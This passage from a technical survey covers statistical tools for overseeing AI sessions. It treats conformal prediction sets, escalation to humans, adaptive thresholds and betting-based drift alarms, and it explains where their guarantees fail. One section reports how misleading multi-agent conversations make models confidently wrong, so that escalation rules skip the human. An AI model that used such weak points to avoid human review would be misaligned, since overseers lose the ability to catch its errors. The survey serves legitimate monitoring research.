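Pang and Margellos reduce this waste by giving each step its own offset. They use half of the calibration trajectories to find offsets that keep the average region small, and the other half to set the threshold. On four datasets of simulated particles, drone flights and daily Covid-19 cases, the regions were 14% to 17% smaller than those of the best earlier method. Offsets can help with a session if the model tends to get worse at about the same turn every time, but not if its error rate jumps at a different turn in each session.

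Whole-session coverage allows up to 10% of sessions to fail and doesn't limit how bad those sessions are. A session with ten misses counts as one failure, the same as a session with one miss. An alarm may be more useful than a set for an overseer who mainly wants to find the sessions where the model broke down. E-valuator, a later system, applies the worst-score idea to alarms.

### Robots that ask for help

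*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used whole-session calibration to decide when a robot should consult a human. In its system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and a fifth option, "an option not listed here", is added. The model then gives each option a probability. The robot carries out the option in the prediction set if there is only one, and a human chooses if there are several.

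The robot's actions affect what it sees next, so its steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks. For each task, they keep the worst score, which comes from the step where the model gave the right option the lowest probability.

Human help could invalidate this calibration because it changes the rest of the task. Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by building their calibration data from tasks in which every earlier step was correct. As long as the prediction set contains the right option, the robot takes it, either on its own or because the human picks it. Until the first miss, when the set leaves out the right option, every earlier step in the new task is therefore correct, as in the calibration tasks. The chance of any miss during the task is at most the target miss rate, so the chance of completing the task is at least one minus that rate.

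A stricter threshold also protects the user against an unlucky calibration set. It is strict enough that, with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration data, the system meets the target for all later tasks. With 400 calibration scenarios, a user who wants 75% success has to aim for about 80%. Labelling 400 multi-step scenarios took about four hours.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's tastes, which the instructions only partly described. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. With a simpler method, which adds options until their probabilities reach a chosen total, the robot succeeded about as often but asked for help at 72% of steps and in every trial.

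KnowNo met its target largely by involving a human in almost every task. This is a poor way to find the few sessions that need attention, because a signal that appears in 92% of sessions barely narrows the search. The approach may still suit a robot whose instructions are often ambiguous.

The guarantee also holds for models with poor confidence estimates, but they ask for help more often. In a single-step kitchen task with an 85% target, Ren and colleagues replaced their PaLM 2 model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list. The share of correct plans stayed at about 87%, but the rate of requests for help rose from 67% to 86%. In principle, an overseer could use such a rise as a sign that the model has got worse. However, the guarantee held because Ren and colleagues calibrated GPT-3.5 separately, whereas the threshold doesn't change when a model gets worse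 during a session.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of help. KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out any step it chooses, but sometimes the user's intent is clear and the robot lacks the skill to do the task. The paper's system predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, describes them in words and uses a vision-language model to judge which one fits the instruction. If the prediction set contains one movement, the robot performs it. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question. If it contains only "none of the above", a human takes control and the robot later trains on the correction.

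Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 pairs of a starting scene and an instruction. The model judged the options two or three times per task, and the score came from its worst judgement. With the best of their scoring methods, coverage reached the 85% target in simulation and on both real tasks. On a task of placing a cup in a bin, human intervention took up 6% of steps, against 10% when a human watched and stepped in at will and 16% when disagreement between several copies of the robot's controller triggered the handover. On a harder task of inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Each question to the user counts as one step, so these figures measure how long humans are in control better than how often the robot interrupts them.

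Longer sessions generally need a higher threshold and produce larger sets, because each extra turn can raise the session's worst score. A 20-turn session would therefore usually need a higher threshold than a sequence of two or three judgements.

### A budget for stopping early

Some agents decide for themselves when to stop. For example, a model that answers questions by searching for documents might run one search or three. As in the debate system, stopping as soon as the prediction set looks good can invalidate the guarantee.

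Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, use a method called MiCP, which sets an error budget and divides it among the turns. At each turn, the model gives 15 sample answers. MiCP groups those that mean the same thing and stops if the answers agree closely enough. The agreement required at each turn depends on that turn's share of the budget.

The budget limits how often MiCP stops on questions for which the right answer has not yet appeared among the samples. Suppose α is 0.1 and the model never finds the right answer to 40% of the questions. MiCP may then stop too early on 10% of those, or 4% of all questions, and the turns share this 4%. A user can give the first turn a large share, which saves time on easy questions, or keep more of the budget for later turns. MiCP uses a separate set of questions to search for a good division.

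The final set contains every sufficiently common answer from all turns so far. If MiCP reaches the last turn without stopping, it also adds the label "Can't Answer". When none of the samples is right, a set with this label counts as covering the question. At 90% coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer can therefore be below 90%.

Zhou and colleagues tested MiCP with three language models on five question-answering datasets, with 300 calibration questions for each dataset and at most three turns. Coverage was at or above the target in nearly every case. Averaged over targets from 75% to 95%, MiCP used between 1.8 and 3 turns per question. The average set contained 2 answers in the best case, but for Qwen3.5-9B on a dataset of questions that require several searches, it contained 43, which is too many for a human reviewer to do much with.

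MiCP makes it safe to choose when to stop, which is a different problem from detecting drift. Its budget covers a process that ends with one final answer, but every turn in the running example has its own answer. Splitting the budget across 20 turns instead of three would also give each turn a much smaller share, so stopping early would require stronger agreement.

### When the new session differs from the old ones

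Whole-session calibration assumes that sessions, rather than individual turns, are exchangeable. This assumption is often more reasonable, but it fails whenever the new session comes from a different population than the calibration sessions.

Suppose a company calibrates on its own engineers' sessions with a coding agent, then offers the agent to customers with harder tasks. The engineers' sessions have a constant error rate of 10%, while in the customers' sessions the rate jumps to 40% at turn 11. If misses are independent and also become four times as common after the jump, the chance of covering all 20 turns falls from 90% to 77%. The bound of Barber and colleagues still applies with sessions in place of turns, and the company can give more weight to past sessions that resemble the new ones. But this weighting requires some sessions with similar users and tasks, which a new deployment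 may not have.

A mixture of users causes a problem that is harder to notice, because the guarantee is an average over sessions. If 5% of the calibration sessions are difficult, the method can meet its 90% target while failing in every difficult session.

A threshold calibrated on 20-turn sessions also carries no guarantee beyond turn 20. If the chance of getting through 20 turns without a miss is 90%, and misses are independent and no more common later on, the chance falls to 81% for 40 turns and 59% for 100. If the model keeps getting worse, the true figures are lower. When the calibration sessions vary in length, the guarantee is an average over all of them, so the longest sessions may have much lower coverage than the short ones.

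Escalation changes the rest of the session too. KnowNo's guarantee holds because the human always returns the system to the path on which the user calibrated it. This requires the human to pick the right option every time, without adding instructions, restarting the task or intervening in any other way. If the human picks a wrong option at turn 8, turns 9 to 20 come from a kind of session that never appeared in the calibration data.

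A miss at turn 8 has the same effect. The model may then act on a wrong answer, and self-conditioning may lead to further errors. KnowNo's calibration data contain only error-free histories, so its threshold doesn't account for this kind of drift. The guarantee still holds because the session already counts as a failure, but the sets at later turns, when the human needs them most, have no guaranteed coverage.

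The user could instead collect calibration sessions with the escalation rule switched on, so that they contain the same interventions as later sessions. But the rule depends on a threshold that is set from those sessions. Changing the threshold changes the interventions, so the user then needs new calibration data. Yuan and colleagues face a version of this problem when their robot learns from human corrections. Its movements change, so they recalibrate the vision-language model before using the robot again.

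A change in context can also invalidate the calibration, even when the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with a made-up conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. With a 95% target, it fell to about 86%.

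The wrong answers lowered the probability that the models gave to the right one. In an illustrative example from Hu and Su, the set includes every answer whose probability meets a threshold of 0.42. A model working alone gives the right answer a probability of 0.55, so the set includes it. After reading the other agents' answers, the model gives the right answer only 0.25 and a wrong answer 0.70. The set then contains only the wrong answer, and the model looks to the human as if it is confident and needs no help.

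Hu and Su also rebuilt the three-model debate system's escalation rule, under which a human steps in unless the set contains exactly one answer. They calibrated it on answers the models gave alone, then added the misleading conversation. When the conversation changed the combined first choice from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer about 12% of the time, so the system would have acted on it without asking a human. For Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model tested alone, the figure was 71%.

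When the other agents disagreed or were all correct, coverage rose to about 94%. An overseer who calibrates on a mixture of these conversations could therefore get 90% coverage on average but much lower coverage in the sessions where all the other agents are wrong. Calibrating on sessions that include other agents helps only if those agents are all wrong about as often in later sessions as in the calibration data.

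## Adjusting prediction sets after every turn

A threshold fixed before the session can't adjust when the model gets worse. If the label for each turn arrives before the next turn begins, the user can make the next set larger when the last one missed the label and smaller when it contained the label. All such methods adapt more slowly when labels arrive late.

### The update rule

The adaptive conformal inference of Gibbs and Candès replaces the fixed target miss rate of split conformal prediction with a level, αₜ, that changes from turn to turn. At a level of 0.05, for example, the threshold is the score that 95% of the calibration scores don't exceed, so the set is larger than at 0.1. After each turn, the user updates the level:

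αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set at turn t missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it. The step size γ controls how much the level changes after each turn. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, and if it rises above 1, the set is empty.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss. If the level starts at 0.1 and the first three sets miss, it falls to 0.055, then 0.01, then −0.035, and the next set lists all eight answers. A full set can't miss, so the level rises by 0.005 per turn and returns to zero after seven full sets.

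With γ = 0.5, a single miss lowers the level from 0.1 to −0.35, so the next seven sets list all eight answers.

### Why long-run coverage holds

The proof first shows that the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update moves the level by less than γ. If the level is below 0, the set contains everything, so the next turn is a success and the level rises. If it is above 1, the set is empty, so the next turn is a miss and the level falls.

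The next step is to add up all the updates over T turns. The intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

final level = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).

Dividing by γT and rearranging gives

share of misses − α = (α₁ − final level) / (γT).

The final level lies between −γ and 1 + γ, so the numerator can't be larger than max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ in either direction. The share of misses therefore differs from α by at most

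(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

which shrinks towards zero as the number of turns grows.

This argument uses only the facts that a set containing every answer never misses and an empty set always misses. It assumes nothing about the model or the data, so the guarantee holds under any kind of drift but provides little information about the model. When answers are open-ended, no list can contain all of them, so a "full set" has to mean handing the turn to a human.

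### What the guarantee is worth in 20 turns

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the bound after 20 turns is 0.95, which is uninformative because the share of misses can't differ from 10% by more than 90 percentage points. After 1,000 turns, the bound is 0.019, so coverage must be between about 88% and 92%.

| Step size γ | Misses in a row before the set lists everything | Bound after 20 turns | Bound after 1,000 turns | Most misses possible in 20 turns |
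|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 23 | 9.05 | 0.181 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.003 | 3 |

The last column is more encouraging than the bound because the bound has to allow for a level that climbs to 1, which can't happen in 20 turns at γ = 0.05. An overseer mainly worries about too many misses, and the sum of the updates limits those directly. At γ = 0.05, the level is negative whenever the number of misses exceeds 2 plus a tenth of the turns so far. The set then lists everything and can't miss. A fifth miss is therefore impossible before turn 21, however badly the model does, so every 20-turn session has at least 80% coverage.

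This guarantee requires larger sets. In the running example, suppose that a set's miss rate equals its level through turn 10, so a set at level 0.1 misses 10% of the time. From turn 11, misses are four times as likely at every level, so the level must fall from 0.1 to 0.025 to restore 90% coverage.

With γ = 0.05, the chance of a miss is 40% at turn 11, about 20% at turn 16 and 14% at turn 20. The last ten turns contain about 2.4 misses on average, compared with 4 for a fixed threshold and 1 for a threshold corrected as soon as the jump occurs. The rule therefore helps within a session, but mostly after several bad turns. It also needs good calibration data, because with 99 calibration cases a level of 0.025 puts the threshold at the second-highest score, which may come from an unusual case.

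A human could treat a full set as an alarm. Under the same assumptions, a full set appears during the first ten turns in only 1.5% of sessions, far below the 26% false alarm rate of taking over at the second error. But it appears by turn 20 in only about 35% of sessions, so the alarm would fail to catch about two thirds of the sessions in which the model got worse. This is partly because the sets grow after the first few misses, which makes further misses less likely. When the rule works well, the human sees the drift in the size of the sets rather than in the number of misses.

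A step size of 0.5 doesn't solve this, because at least 87% of sessions would then have a full set by turn 8, before anything has gone wrong with the model.

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of γ = 0.005 in their experiments, which ran for thousands of steps. In a 20-turn session, a step size this small is almost the same as a fixed threshold, since even 20 misses in a row lower the level only from 0.1 to 0.01. Under simplifying assumptions about the drift, they also derive the step size that minimises their bound on the coverage error, which is the square root of twice the average change in the ideal level per turn. If the ideal level falls by 0.075 once every 20 turns, this gives γ ≈ 0.09, at which two misses in a row produce a full set. However, the overseer doesn't know how large the drift will be, and the derivation assumes that the process has already run for a long time.

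### The objection from useless sets

A method that includes every possible answer on 90% of turns and none on the other 10% also meets the long-run target of 90% coverage. In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) used this example to argue against judging adaptive methods by coverage alone. Adaptive conformal inference behaves almost the same way when its step size is very large. At γ = 10, each miss lowers the error level used to build the sets by 9, and each success raises it by 1. A miss is therefore followed by eight or nine sets containing every answer, and then soon by another miss.

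The rule can fail in the same way with moderate step sizes, though less obviously. Its level may swing between much too high, which causes misses, and much too low, which makes the sets needlessly large. Coverage can then average 90% even though hardly any set is the right size.

Bastani and colleagues propose a stricter requirement, threshold-calibrated coverage. For each threshold, coverage must approach 90% on the turns that use it. The useless device fails because its coverage is 100% on turns with one threshold and 0% on turns with the other. Their algorithm, MVP, meets the requirement for any sequence of data, and can also meet it separately within overlapping groups of turns that the user defines in advance.

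However, the requirement splits an already short session into smaller groups of turns. If MVP uses four thresholds five times each in a 20-turn session, chance alone makes coverage at each threshold vary with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so there are too few turns to tell a well-calibrated threshold from a bad one.

Another way to rule out useless sets is to measure regret, which is the method's total loss minus the total loss of the best single threshold. At a 90% target, the loss on each turn is 0.9 times the gap between the threshold and the right answer's score if the threshold is too low, and 0.1 times the gap if it is too high. Over many turns, the single threshold with the lowest total loss is the one that covers 90% of the right answers.

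Suppose the right answer has a score of 0.2 at every turn, on a scale from 0 to 1. A constant threshold of 0.2 has no loss. The useless device sets the threshold to 1 on nine turns in ten and to 0 on the rest. It loses 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 on each turn with a full set and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 on each turn with an empty one, or 0.09 per turn on average. Its average regret per turn therefore stays at about 0.09, whereas a good method's shrinks towards zero.

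Neither low regret nor the right coverage guarantees the other, so researchers have to prove both for each method. The average set size is easier for a human reviewer to interpret, and it also shows that the device is useless.

### What tests on long streams show

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive rule on stock volatility, where the fixed threshold had failed for Fannie Mae in 2008. The rule kept coverage over two-year periods close to 90%, and coverage varied no more than it would have if each day's prediction had missed independently with probability 10%. They also simulated the 2020 US election night, predicting Joe Biden's vote in about 3,000 counties that reported from east to west. Coverage with a fixed threshold dropped sharply when the count moved to a new time zone, while coverage with the adaptive rule stayed close to 90%. However, they measured coverage over 300 counties at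 a time, so a bad stretch of ten counties would barely affect the figure.

The choice of score also made a large difference to coverage. In the stock test, the score was normally the prediction error divided by the predicted volatility, which made calm and turbulent periods comparable. Without this division, coverage swung much further from the target, even with the adaptive rule. For an AI session, this suggests choosing a score that means roughly the same thing at turn 5 and turn 15.

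Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, tested the rule on data from real conversations with ChatGPT. Green SARC is a system that limits what AI agents spend by predicting how many tokens a step will use before allowing it. Besanson calibrated an upper limit for this prediction on short conversations and then applied it to long ones, with a target coverage of 90%. With a fixed threshold, coverage rose to 98.8%, so the limits were higher than necessary and the system would have blocked steps that were within budget. The adaptive rule with γ = 0.02 brought coverage back to 90.0%.

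This is weaker evidence than it looks. The test pooled 29,314 turns from many conversations. If the level starts at 0.1, the long-run bound guarantees that average coverage over that many turns is within 0.2 percentage points of 90%, whatever the data. So the result confirms that the rule works as proved, but it doesn't show how quickly coverage recovers within one conversation. The test also concerned the length of replies rather than their correctness. The shift made the fixed threshold too cautious, the opposite of the problem in the running example.

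Gao, Wang and Yu, in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation*, applied the rule to forecasts of AI agents' quality scores, tracking 50 agents with hourly signals. After a new agent version was released, the prediction intervals widened by 35% and later narrowed. This is a sensible response to a real change in an AI system, but the changes happened between versions, over hours or days, rather than between the turns of a session.

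### Several step sizes at once

The right step size depends on how fast the model is changing, which the user doesn't know. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) therefore run eight copies of the rule in parallel, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. Their method, DtACI, averages the eight levels, giving more weight to copies with low recent losses. It also moves a little weight back to every copy at each turn, so that a copy that did badly in the past can recover quickly when conditions change.

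The method limits the regret over any stretch of a length chosen in advance. The limit is looser if the ideal level moves a lot during that stretch. Exact long-run coverage requires two tuning parameters to shrink towards zero over time, which gives more weight to old data. Gibbs and Candès advise against shrinking them when the rate of drift may change, and report that the coverage error from not shrinking them is small in practice.

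In simulations with jumps of varying size, DtACI adjusted its step size faster than AgACI, an earlier method that also combines several step sizes but weighs all past losses about equally. MVP, which also relies heavily on old data, did well only when nothing changed. DtACI did slightly worse than both in that stable case because its step size can never reach zero. Gibbs and Candès looked for the swings between high and low levels that Bastani and colleagues had warned about, and found no sign of them in DtACI's results on real data.

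In a session of 20 turns, DtACI has little time to learn which step size works best. It starts with equal weights, so at first it behaves like a single rule with γ ≈ 0.03, the average of the eight step sizes. Gibbs and Candès tune the weights for stretches of 500 steps. With that tuning, if one copy is still at a level of 0.1 and a faster one has reached 0, a miss reduces the slow copy's relative weight by at most about 22%. After four such misses, the slow copy still has more than a third of its original relative weight. A user could tune the method for shorter stretches, but it would then react more to chance.

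An overseer with a few hundred labelled past sessions could instead try several values of γ on them and pick the one that best balances misses against set size. How well that value works would depend on how closely the new session resembles the old ones, but the limit on misses for the chosen step size, such as four at γ = 0.05, would still hold.

### Guarantees over every stretch of a session

A method can have low regret over a whole session and still do badly for ten turns in a row. In *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed SAOCP, which limits regret over stretches of every length at the same time.

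SAOCP starts a new copy of an updating rule at every turn. Each copy's lifetime is a constant times the largest power of two that divides the number of the turn it starts on. If the constant is 8, a copy that starts at turn 11 lasts 8 turns, one that starts at turn 12 lasts 32, and one that starts at turn 16 lasts 128. The copy that starts at turn 12 uses no labels from before the jump, so the ten good turns don't slow its adjustment. SAOCP combines the active copies and gives more weight to those that have recently done better than the combination.

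The copies also adjust the threshold directly instead of the level. In the original rule, the threshold is always one of the past scores until the set suddenly expands to include every possible answer. If scores after a jump are higher than all earlier ones, a directly adjusted threshold can rise past the earlier scores in steps. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that this mattered most when the underlying predictions were inaccurate.

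SAOCP's regret guarantee is too loose for a short session. For scores between 0 and 1, it limits regret over a stretch of k turns to 15√(k(log T + 1)). With k = T = 20, this limit is about 134, but the total loss over 20 turns can't exceed 18. For a whole session, the limit stays above the largest possible loss until the session has about 2,450 turns. SAOCP also guarantees approximate coverage within every stretch, but only under extra assumptions, including that the distribution of scores doesn't vary too much within the stretch.

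The experiments are more relevant because Bhatnagar and colleagues measured coverage over the worst 20 consecutive steps in each test. They used more than 5,000 time series, such as hourly and daily economic data, and tested the methods on the last 120 steps of each. The table shows, for three of the methods, the gap between coverage in the worst window and the 90% target, averaged over the series. Ordinary conformal prediction here weights all past scores equally, and the weighted version favours recent scores in the way Barber and colleagues recommend.

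| Data and forecasting model | Ordinary conformal | Weighted conformal | SAOCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly data, decision trees | 25 points | 20 points | 14 points |
| Daily data, decision trees | 47 points | 42 points | 21 points |
| Daily data, Prophet (a model based only on time) | 61 points | 56 points | 17 points |

Even ideal sets would rarely score below 10 points on this measure, because a window with no misses is already 10 points off target. SAOCP's 14 points on the hourly data is therefore close to what chance alone would produce. An error of 17 points means the worst window has about five misses instead of the target of two, if coverage in that window is too low rather than too high. The worst window for ordinary conformal prediction on the same data has about 14 misses.

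This is the best evidence that adaptive methods can help over 20 steps. But the experiment used part of each series to set up the methods before the test began, and economic data tend to change more smoothly than the error rate of an agent that has just misread a file. In a second experiment, Bhatnagar and colleagues switched an image classifier between clean and badly corrupted images every 500 steps. Measured over windows of 100 images, SAOCP's coverage stayed closer to 90% around the switches than that of the older methods.

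SF-OGD, the rule that SAOCP runs many copies of, did almost as well in several of these tests and is much simpler. It divides each step by a running measure of the size of past steps, so it adapts more slowly as misses accumulate. It guarantees long-run coverage, but the bound on its coverage error shrinks very slowly. Jun and Ohn (2026) derive an explicit bound for a close variant in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*. At α = 0.1, that bound is still far above 1 after a million turns, so the case for SF-OGD rests on experiments.

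### Smaller steps and control theory

*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that with a constant step size, the rule keeps producing empty or full sets forever, even when the model never changes, because unlucky runs of misses or successes keep occurring. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold settles at the right value on stable data, and long-run coverage still holds however the data change.

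Shrinking steps suit a long, mostly stable stream, but they are the wrong choice for a session that may get worse halfway through. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes a version in which the step size depends only on the turn number. If the initial step is divided by the square root of the turn number, the step at turn 11 is about 30% of the first, so the rule adjusts slowly to a late rise in errors, when the user most needs it to adjust. The user could reset the step to its original size after a suspected change, but this requires a way to detect the change.

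Conformal PID control, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani introduced in 2023, borrows from the controllers that keep a room at a set temperature and combines three adjustments. The first raises the threshold after each miss and lowers it after each success, as in the direct version of the adaptive rule. The second depends on how much the running total of misses is above or below the target, and becomes strong when that gap is large. The third forecasts the next score, so it can enlarge the set before a miss happens.

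Only the forecast could help at turn 11 itself, and only if something before the jump predicts it. This may be possible when scores rise steadily as the context gets longer, but it doesn't work for a sudden change, such as a misread file, because the earlier scores look normal. The other two adjustments, like the basic rule, react only after misses.

### Recomputing old scores

All of these methods keep past scores as they were, so after a change the list mixes errors from the old situation with errors from the new one. Jun and Ohn's method, RetroAdj, updates the prediction model after every label and then recomputes all the past errors in its window with the updated model.

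For a fair measure of error, each recomputed error should come from a model fitted without that case. Refitting the model once for every past case would take too long, but some types of regression allow a shortcut. The error on case i from a model fitted without it equals the error from the model fitted to all the cases, divided by 1 − Sᵢᵢ, where Sᵢᵢ measures how strongly the case's own value affects its prediction. RetroAdj combines these errors with adaptive conformal inference or one of its variants, so it keeps their long-run guarantees.

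In one simulation with 1,000 data points, the relationship between inputs and outputs changed abruptly after the first 250. With the basic adaptive rule, RetroAdj covered 90.5% of outcomes over the whole test. The same regression method without recomputed errors covered 95.5%, with intervals 43% wider, because large errors from the outdated model kept the threshold too high.

The local results were similar. RetroAdj's coverage stayed close to 90% after the change, while the other methods' coverage took much longer to settle. On real data, including the share price of the insurer AIG before and after the 2008 crisis, the other methods' coverage fell sharply and then recovered gradually, while RetroAdj's stayed nearly constant. But Jun and Ohn average local coverage over 250 steps, which is more than twelve sessions in the running example. A severe drop in coverage lasting ten steps could lower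 this average by only a few points.

RetroAdj also can't be applied directly to a language model, because nobody refits a large model after every turn and the shortcut works only for certain kinds of regression. An overseer could use it on a small regression model that predicts a number from the session, such as how long the next step will take. To predict which of eight options is correct, RetroAdj would need a different way to recompute the scores, and a few labels after turn 11 would give it little to learn from.

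### Borrowing from parallel sessions

A single session produces only one label per turn, but a company may run dozens of similar sessions at once. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, developed a method called W-TQA for situations like this. In one example, the method sets the prediction interval for a Japanese share using the results of the US trading day, which are known before the Tokyo market opens.

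Applied to AI sessions, W-TQA would set the threshold for turn 11 of a new session using the right answers' scores from turn 11 of other sessions. It gives more weight to sessions whose past features resemble those of the new one. With 30 equally similar sessions and a 90% target, the threshold would be the 28th smallest of the 30 scores. W-TQA also adjusts the level after each miss or success in the new session, as adaptive conformal inference does.

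If this level falls so low that the set would contain everything, W-TQA uses the highest score from the other sessions instead. This keeps the sets informative, but they can miss. The original rule's automatic limit on misses then no longer holds, so Tu and Giesecke need further assumptions to prove long-run coverage.

Parallel sessions can help as early as turn 11, before the new session has had a miss. If a faulty software update makes every agent worse at that turn, the scores from the other sessions already reflect the higher error rate. Methods that learn from one session alone cannot adjust to a sudden change this early.

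The benefit is much smaller if sessions get worse at different times. Suppose half of the sessions have got worse, and misses are four times as likely in those sessions at any given level. Averaging 90% coverage then requires a level of 0.04, which gives 96% coverage in the sessions that haven't changed and 84% in the others. Similarity weights could narrow this gap, but W-TQA compares averages of features since the start of each session. If a session changes at turn 11, turns 11 to 15 make up only a third of the average at the end of turn 15.

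As in the bound for weighted calibration data, the guarantee at each turn weakens as the other sessions differ more from the new one. Tu and Giesecke prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of observed data is enough to determine how large these differences are. They construct two scenarios that cannot be told apart before the current label arrives, even if every earlier label is known, although the prediction set never misses in one and misses half the time in the other.

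In tests on four real datasets from finance, retail and electricity, W-TQA had the highest coverage for the units that were hardest to cover. The comparison with other units helped most when the target had few labels of its own, and the adaptive level became more useful as labels accumulated. In a 20-turn session, the overseer always has few labels, so well-matched parallel sessions could help more than a better update rule. The overseer has to judge from knowledge of the tasks whether the sessions are well matched, because a failure confined to one session would not show up in the others.

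## Tests that raise an alarm when errors exceed a limit

A sequential test raises an alarm directly, whereas adaptive prediction sets leave the human to judge from their size whether something has gone wrong. In its basic form, the test needs the label for each turn before the next turn begins.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary significance test calculates the chance of seeing at least as many errors as observed so far if the model still erred 10% of the time. The user raises an alarm if that chance is at most 5%. This keeps the false alarm rate at 5% or less if the user runs the test once, at a turn chosen in advance.

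Suppose the human runs the test after every turn instead. It then raises an alarm if the second error comes by turn 3, the third by turn 8, the fourth by turn 14 or the fifth by turn 20. Each test has a false alarm rate below 5%, but over a 20-turn session in which the error rate never changes, the chance that at least one raises an alarm is about 9%.

The chance of a false alarm keeps rising in longer sessions, eventually to 100%. An ordinary test raises an alarm when the number of errors is a roughly fixed number of standard deviations above its expected value. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a count that runs forever will exceed any such boundary sooner or later. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that someone who checks a model every day at the 5% level will almost certainly see false alarms within a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms in systems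 that use one language model to grade another. A standard test on a rolling window of recent results raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

The human could divide the 5% among the 20 tests, giving each 0.25%. This is valid but stricter than necessary. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) points out that such corrections ignore the dependence between the tests, which share most of their data.

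### Betting against the model

A betting test avoids the problem by using a single running measure of evidence. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe it as a gambler who bets that the model errs more often than the user permits. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. After each labelled turn, the test multiplies the wealth by

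1 + λ(z − ε).

Here z is the loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and ε is the permitted error rate. The bet λ sets how much of the wealth is at stake. The user may change λ each turn but must choose it before seeing the label. λ must lie between 0 and 1/ε so that the wealth never becomes negative. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the false alarm rate the user accepts.

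In the running example, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so the test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. With λ = 10/3, an error multiplies the wealth by 4 and a right answer multiplies it by 2/3. If the model gets two answers right and then makes three errors, the wealth goes from 1 to 0.67, 0.44, 1.8, 7.1 and 28.4, and the test raises an alarm at turn 5. In general, the alarm comes at the third error if that happens by turn 5, otherwise at the fourth if that happens by turn 10, at the fifth by turn 14, or at the sixth by turn 19.

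The proof of the false alarm guarantee has two steps. Suppose that at every turn, whatever has happened so far, the chance of an error is at most ε. The expected value of z − ε is then zero or negative, so the expected multiplier is at most 1. The wealth is therefore not expected to grow, which makes it a test martingale. (Strictly, it is a supermartingale, because it may be expected to shrink.)

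Suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Stopping can't turn an unfavourable game into a favourable one, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. If the gambler reaches 20 with probability P, the expected final wealth is at least 20 × P, because wealth is never negative. So 20 × P ≤ 1, and P is at most 5%. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds for sessions of any length.

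The errors don't have to be independent. The guarantee covers a model that becomes more error-prone after each mistake, as long as its chance of an error never rises above 10%. If it does, an alarm no longer counts as false.

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and, if the tested hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the user stops. Every test martingale is an e-process. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives a short argument that every valid sequential test is equivalent to some e-process with a threshold. For a test with a 5% false alarm rate, this e-process can be 0 until the alarm and 20 afterwards, so its expected value under the hypothesis is at most 20 × 0.05 = 1. Any valid test can therefore be written in the betting format, but poorly chosen bets can make the alarm very slow.

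### How many turns the alarm takes

Wealth grows by multiplication, so its logarithm grows by addition. If the model errs with probability p, the fastest average growth in the logarithm per turn is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)),

which is the KL divergence between the actual and the permitted error rate. The bet that achieves it is λ = (p − ε)/(ε(1 − ε)). Dividing ln(1/δ) by this growth gives a rough estimate of how many labelled turns the test needs. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses the same formula for a false alarm rate of 1% and evidence of 0.05 per observation, and gets about 92 observations.

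In the running example, the error rate jumps to 40%. The best bet is then 10/3, and the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln(2/3) = 0.31 per turn. Reaching ln 20, which is 3.0, therefore takes about 10 labelled turns. If the test started with a wealth of 1 at turn 11, the alarm would come near turn 20, just as the session ends. If the error rate rose only to 20%, the best bet would be 10/9, the logarithm would grow by an average of 0.044 per turn, and the test would need about 67 labelled turns, more than three times the length of the session.

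These figures assume that the test begins exactly when the model gets worse. A test that starts at turn 1 loses wealth while the model is working well. With one error in the first ten turns, the wealth falls to 4 × (2/3)⁹, or about 0.10. It then has to grow by a factor of about 190 instead of 20, which takes 17 turns instead of 10. The expected alarm moves to turn 27, after the end of the session. The test still raises an alarm by turn 20 in about 30% of sessions, because some sessions have more errors than expected, but this figure would be 64% if the test started at turn 11.

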